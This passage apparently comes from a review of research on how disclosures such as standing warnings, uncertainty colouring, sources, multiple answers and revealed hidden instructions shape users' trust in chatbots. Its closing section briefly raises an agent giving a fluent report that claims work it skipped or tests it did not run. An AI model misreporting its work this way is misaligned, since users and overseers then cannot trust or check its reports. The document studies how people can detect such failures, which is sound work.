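Backups and permission controls limit the damage when users misjudge a system, but don't correct the misjudgement. Designers can try to correct it with disclosures, which tell users something about the system that a reply alone doesn't show, such as a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, a sign of how confident the model was, other answers it could have given, or the hidden instructions it received. Most experiments on disclosures concern factual errors, such as a wrong claim about the population of Brazil. They seldom test whether people notice that a model has broken an instruction, let alone whether they can tell why.

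### Lower trust and better calibration

A disclosure can change what people believe about a system, how much they say they trust it, or which of its answers they accept. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. They argue that researchers often fail to distinguish whether people suspect that an answer is wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured suspicion or checking directly.

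Users' reports of their own trust can also mislead. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how invented facts had affected their trust in language models. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss had apparently not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

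Ryser and colleagues describe the overall pattern as calibration, partly because some people said they trusted a model less when more was at stake. That habit is sensible, but someone who comes to doubt every answer is no better at picking out the wrong ones, and the survey could not compare people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A general warning makes users less willing to accept any answer, while a more specific cue makes them doubt mainly the wrong ones:

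| | No disclosure | General warning | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct decisions in total | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Correct decisions if 160 of the 200 answers are right | 144 | 120 | 152 |

The general warning doesn't increase the number of correct decisions, because users reject 20 more right answers as well as 20 more wrong ones. A study that reported only how many wrong answers people accepted would make the warning look like a success. With a better chatbot, whose answers are right 80% of the time, the same warning leads to 24 fewer correct decisions. The warning can still be useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. For example, a nurse who double-checks every drug dose wastes some time, but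 one wrong dose could kill a patient.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures this with a ratio. For cases in which a person's first answer differed from the model's advice, it divides the share of good advice the person followed by the share of bad advice they followed. At a ratio of 1, people follow bad advice as often as good. However, a higher ratio doesn't always mean better decisions. In the example above, the general warning raises the ratio from 1.33 to 1.5, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. The two shares are therefore worth reading separately.

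### Standing warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Cheng and Murthy (2026) point out in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that Claude's notice sat below the text box in the smallest font on the screen as of January 2026.

Printing the warning in larger type might not help much. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in which medical students used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. Seeing the standard warning made no detectable difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. One likely reason is that the same warning appears under every answer, so it gives readers no grounds for doubting one answer more than another. The warning may also tell people little they don't already know, since 82% of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed had heard that language models make things up.

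An experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), also in the review, showed even more clearly that trust can change without a change in judgement. Warning people in advance about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before.

Bo and colleagues got a better result from a disclaimer. They gave 400 American crowdworkers two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate by eye how many objects were in the jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, with a small bonus for getting it right. The researchers chose the advice on the logic questions so that half of it was wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information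 and adapt it, because the model might not know the full context.

On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. This was the only significant improvement in Bo's ratio from any design tested. But the reminder had no significant effect on how many logic questions people got right. Across all groups, 36.0% of the logic answers were correct before the advice and 46.1% after it. If people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it, 62.1% would have been correct. On the jars, the reminder made people move less towards the model's number but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

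The reminder may have worked better than ChatGPT's notice because it was part of the advice and told people to do something. Its success could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared three designs on several measures and two tasks. Each participant saw the reminder at most four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it over longer use, as hospital staff do with alarms that are usually false.

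Warnings that describe where a system goes wrong look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of an AI's typical failures in three tasks, and people then caught more of its errors. Such descriptions help users decide which answers to check. "This chatbot often exceeds word limits in long summaries" would give a user a reason to count the words in a long summary, whereas "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to everything it writes. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted warnings limited. Someone also has to know the failures well enough to write them down, and revise the list whenever the model changes.

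### Showing how sure the model was

Since a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, a designer can colour the tokens that had a low probability. For another group of participants, Bo and colleagues coloured tokens red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. This made people better at ignoring bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice, so the ratio did not clearly improve. They also rated the advice less favourably than people who saw it without colours.

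The colours can easily mark the wrong words. A model may give similar probabilities to "large" and "big", a choice that makes no difference to the reader, and a high probability to a wrong number. Bo and colleagues told participants that coloured words were uncertain but not how they had measured the uncertainty, so a participant could reasonably have thought that pink marked a doubtful claim. Highlighting has worked in other settings. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced over-reliance when people used a language model to search for information about cars.

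A third group in Bo's experiment saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. They were better at ignoring bad advice on both tasks, but they took significantly longer and sometimes ignored good advice on the jars. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. A product that asked users how sure they felt would not have caught these mistakes.

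Another approach is to express the model's uncertainty in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. They call the difference the calibration gap. If the model's internal confidence in a set of answers averages 60% and readers' confidence averages 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average confidence could be right even if they were equally confident in correct and incorrect answers.

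Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions when the answers came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The second improvement is more important, because a blanket warning could reduce average confidence without helping anyone find the wrong answers. The adjusted explanations expressed more doubt about some answers than others, which gave people some information about each one.

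The method works only if the model's stated confidence is reliable, and often it isn't, as the title of *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) suggests. A chatbot that writes "90% sure" beside answers that are right 60% of the time would make users' judgement worse.

The exact wording may matter too. In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had people look up medical information with a search engine built on a language model. Some of its answers opened with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others expressed doubt impersonally. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reviewed this and similar work in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and concluded that some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't. First-person doubt sounds like a person weighing their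 own knowledge, so even while it makes users more careful, it could also strengthen their view of the model as person-like.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and some add links to sources. To test how each affects people's answers, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight obscure questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with an answer from a fictional system, again called Theta, and half of these were wrong. Theta's answer appeared alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last row is the average of the rows for right and wrong answers.

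| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious: when Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is closer to the effect of the specific cue in the invented example. But when an explanation was added to the sources, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

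Even the best result looks poor next to the 50% that guessing would have achieved, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. This made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its right ones. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot count on.

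Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open one, and 19.5% if they had none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more. Still, having sources seems to have helped some people who never read them. A few participants took the absence of links as a warning sign, which would be risky with a chatbot that invents references.

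People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of cases) than when it didn't (83.3%). In one such explanation, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve questions had a contradictory explanation, so something else about those three might have caused the difference. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues makes that less likely, because planted contradictions also reduced agreement there.

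Noticing contradictions improves calibration when they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. In Kim's material, they appeared only in explanations of wrong answers, so users who distrusted contradictory explanations did better. In Chen's material, right and wrong answers contained them equally often, so rejecting every contradictory answer would not have helped.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9. The researchers then had participants try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. Some said that seeing ChatGPT repeat the same answer reassured them.

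### One answer or ten

A chat window shows only one of the replies a model could have given. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether seeing several replies would make people trust a model more appropriately and think of it less as a person. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the light bulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance, and saw GPT-4's answers in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences in matching colours. The researchers asked participants to imagine having put the question to the model ten separate times.

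The number of answers had no significant effect on participants' ratings of trust, human-likeness or mental effort. The study had 19 participants, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Most of them studied computing and had little tendency to see machines as human, so showing them ten answers could not have reduced that tendency much. So and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple responses did encourage people to think more critically.

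In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence, so the average might not move even if the ten answers affected individuals. One participant, after seeing different answers to a logic puzzle, decided the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took the variety in answers about the light bulb as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable". A third found ten different attempts at the puzzle "very lifelike", and a fourth said that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the wording. So an interface intended to reveal random sampling gave some people another reason to see the model as human.

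Participants could misread agreement among the answers just as easily. One who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought the model must be drawing on a reliable source or database, the same search-engine view that came up in earlier interviews.

Consistency is some evidence of accuracy, but not proof. Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and that it gives the same answer ten times in a row on 90% of those 70 questions and on half of the other 30. All ten answers then agree on 78 questions, and they are right on 63 of them. An answer repeated all ten times is therefore right 81% of the time, compared with 70% for an answer seen only once.

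The majority answer can be wrong, as a logic puzzle in Swoopes's paper shows. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies printed in the paper begin by naming Keira. Two of those eight later reach Clarissa through their reasoning but don't correct the opening sentence. Readers would do better to treat the disagreement as a reason to solve the puzzle themselves than to choose the most common answer.

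### Disclosing how the system works

Other designs are meant to influence users' beliefs about the system as a whole. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) had 16 people carry out four searches with a chatbot that found web pages and wrote answers from them. The simplest of its four versions showed only the answer. Each of the others added one feature to the version before it: links to the sources, then the search query the chatbot had sent, then a line indicating whether the answer appeared in the sources.

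People noticed the links and liked them, but most did not conclude that the chatbot had searched the web. Some had seen chatbots invent links or attach them afterwards, so they could infer little from a list of sources about where the answer came from. Only three participants, who already understood these systems fairly well, inferred from the links alone that the chatbot had searched. Two others did so once they also saw the query. The query was meant to show that the chatbot used earlier parts of the conversation, but participants mainly used it to repeat the search themselves. Seeing the links and query therefore helped people check answers more than it changed their explanation of how the chatbot worked.

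Satisfaction averaged 5.00 out of 7 with the plainest version of the chatbot, then 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 as the researchers added information. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency made people more aware of the chatbot's errors, which would be a good reason for satisfaction to fall. But everyone used the four versions in the same order, so tiredness or an irrelevant link in an earlier search could also have lowered the later scores. The researchers did not measure whether people accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

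*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) is the disclosure experiment closest to the subject of broken instructions. Yun, Taranova and Wang built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it for about 26 days on average. Participants knew that Day was an AI that mimicked a person, but not that it had conversational goals. Before each session, one model read the whole history, wrote a psychological profile of the user and set goals for the next conversation. A second model received these notes and talked to the user. In some periods Day's instructions were to keep digging into a topic even if the user tried to avoid it, and in others to get bored and change the subject.

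These hidden instructions made Day seem wilful. When one participant tried to steer the conversation away from law school, Day kept returning to it. She also asked it to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", but it went on saying "boyfriend" and explained that "partner" felt too formal. About half of the participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, which in a sense it did, because the researchers had written one for it.

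At the end of the study, in a single 40-minute interview, Yun and colleagues showed participants their own chat history, then excerpts from other people's conversations, and finally Day's profile of them, its memories and its goals. All 22 saw their past conversations differently afterwards. One had thought that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", then realised that in those weeks it never went deeper with anyone. The disclosure corrected this participant's belief that Day had adjusted to them, when its hidden instructions required the behaviour.

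After the disclosure, participants still used human terms, saying for example that Day "wanted depth". By then the phrase was a fair summary of the instructions, and participants could have used it to predict Day's next question quite well, so it need not mean the disclosure failed. Sixteen of the 22 also still believed that Day had adapted to them in a meaningful way. That belief is more doubtful, though it may have been partly true, because the chatbot did update its notes between sessions.

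Participants disagreed about whether they wanted to know how the chatbot, Day, worked. One compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding it. Another feared he would keep looking for tricks in the conversation. Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired. Yun and colleagues therefore propose showing such information on request. Their study shows that people changed their account of what Day had done. It doesn't show that they became better at predicting what Day would do next, because it didn't ask them to make predictions and had no control group that didn't see the information.

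So and colleagues propose changing the interface itself. They argue that a chat window presents the model as another person because it borrows the look of a messaging app, with its turns, pauses and friendly greetings. Some of their proposals make the model's process visible, for instance with short animations that show part of it while the user waits for a reply. Others exaggerate the human features until they become uncomfortable. They also give examples of other forms an interface could take, such as a boombox that generates music to match a dance and a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder.

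They have not tested whether any of this improves people's judgement. Chen's results suggest that the animations are more likely to help, because videos explaining how a model works made people more alert to contradictions, while videos calling it a tool did not. A chatbot shaped like a boombox might lead people to think of the model as a program instead of a person, since they expect the same button to play the same thing each time.

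### From wrong facts to broken instructions

Users can often judge an instruction failure more easily than a factual error. Someone who sets a 400-word limit can count the words, whereas someone who asks an obscure question doesn't know the answer. Users lose this advantage when they can't see the evidence, as when an agent reports that it ran every test. They also usually can't see the cause of either kind of error.

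General warnings should help no more with instruction failures than with factual errors, because they do not identify which rule the model may have broken. The finding about explanations, however, probably applies to instruction failures too. If a paragraph of reasons makes people accept a wrong answer about South America, a fluent report will presumably make them believe that an agent did work it skipped. The trained confessions that OpenAI tested could have the same effect unless users can check their contents.

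For an agent, the equivalent of a source is a link from each claim in its report to the log entry or changed file that supports it. The permission experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompts were fuller, came close to testing this. Links would help only if people opened them, and most of Kim's participants did not. Quoting the relevant log line in the report would avoid that problem.

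Colouring words to show the model's uncertainty looks much less useful. For example, a 460-word summary breaks a 400-word limit through its total length rather than any single word, and the model may assign a high probability to every word in it.

Multiple answers should be more useful for instructions than for facts. A model can give the same answer about Jupiter ten times and still be wrong. But if it writes ten summaries, the user can count the words in each and find, for example, that seven meet the limit. This shows how often the model follows the rule on that request, and should make the user less likely to credit the latest rewording for one good result. The method works only when the user can check whether the model complied and the task is safe to repeat. Testing how often an agent asks before deleting email, for example, would require a copy of the inbox.

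When a failure comes from conflicting instructions, disclosing the hidden ones is the most direct way to show users the cause. A user who could see that the system prompt asks for bulleted key points at the end of every summary would have little reason to think that the chatbot had misread the request. This disclosure would not help when a rule was lost in compaction, because the user would need to see what the compaction summary left out. Yun's interviews suggest that people can use such information to revise a mistaken explanation after the fact. To test whether it also changes their behavior, researchers could plant a conflicting instruction in a system prompt, reveal it to half of the users, and count how many in each group keep rewording a request that cannot succeed.
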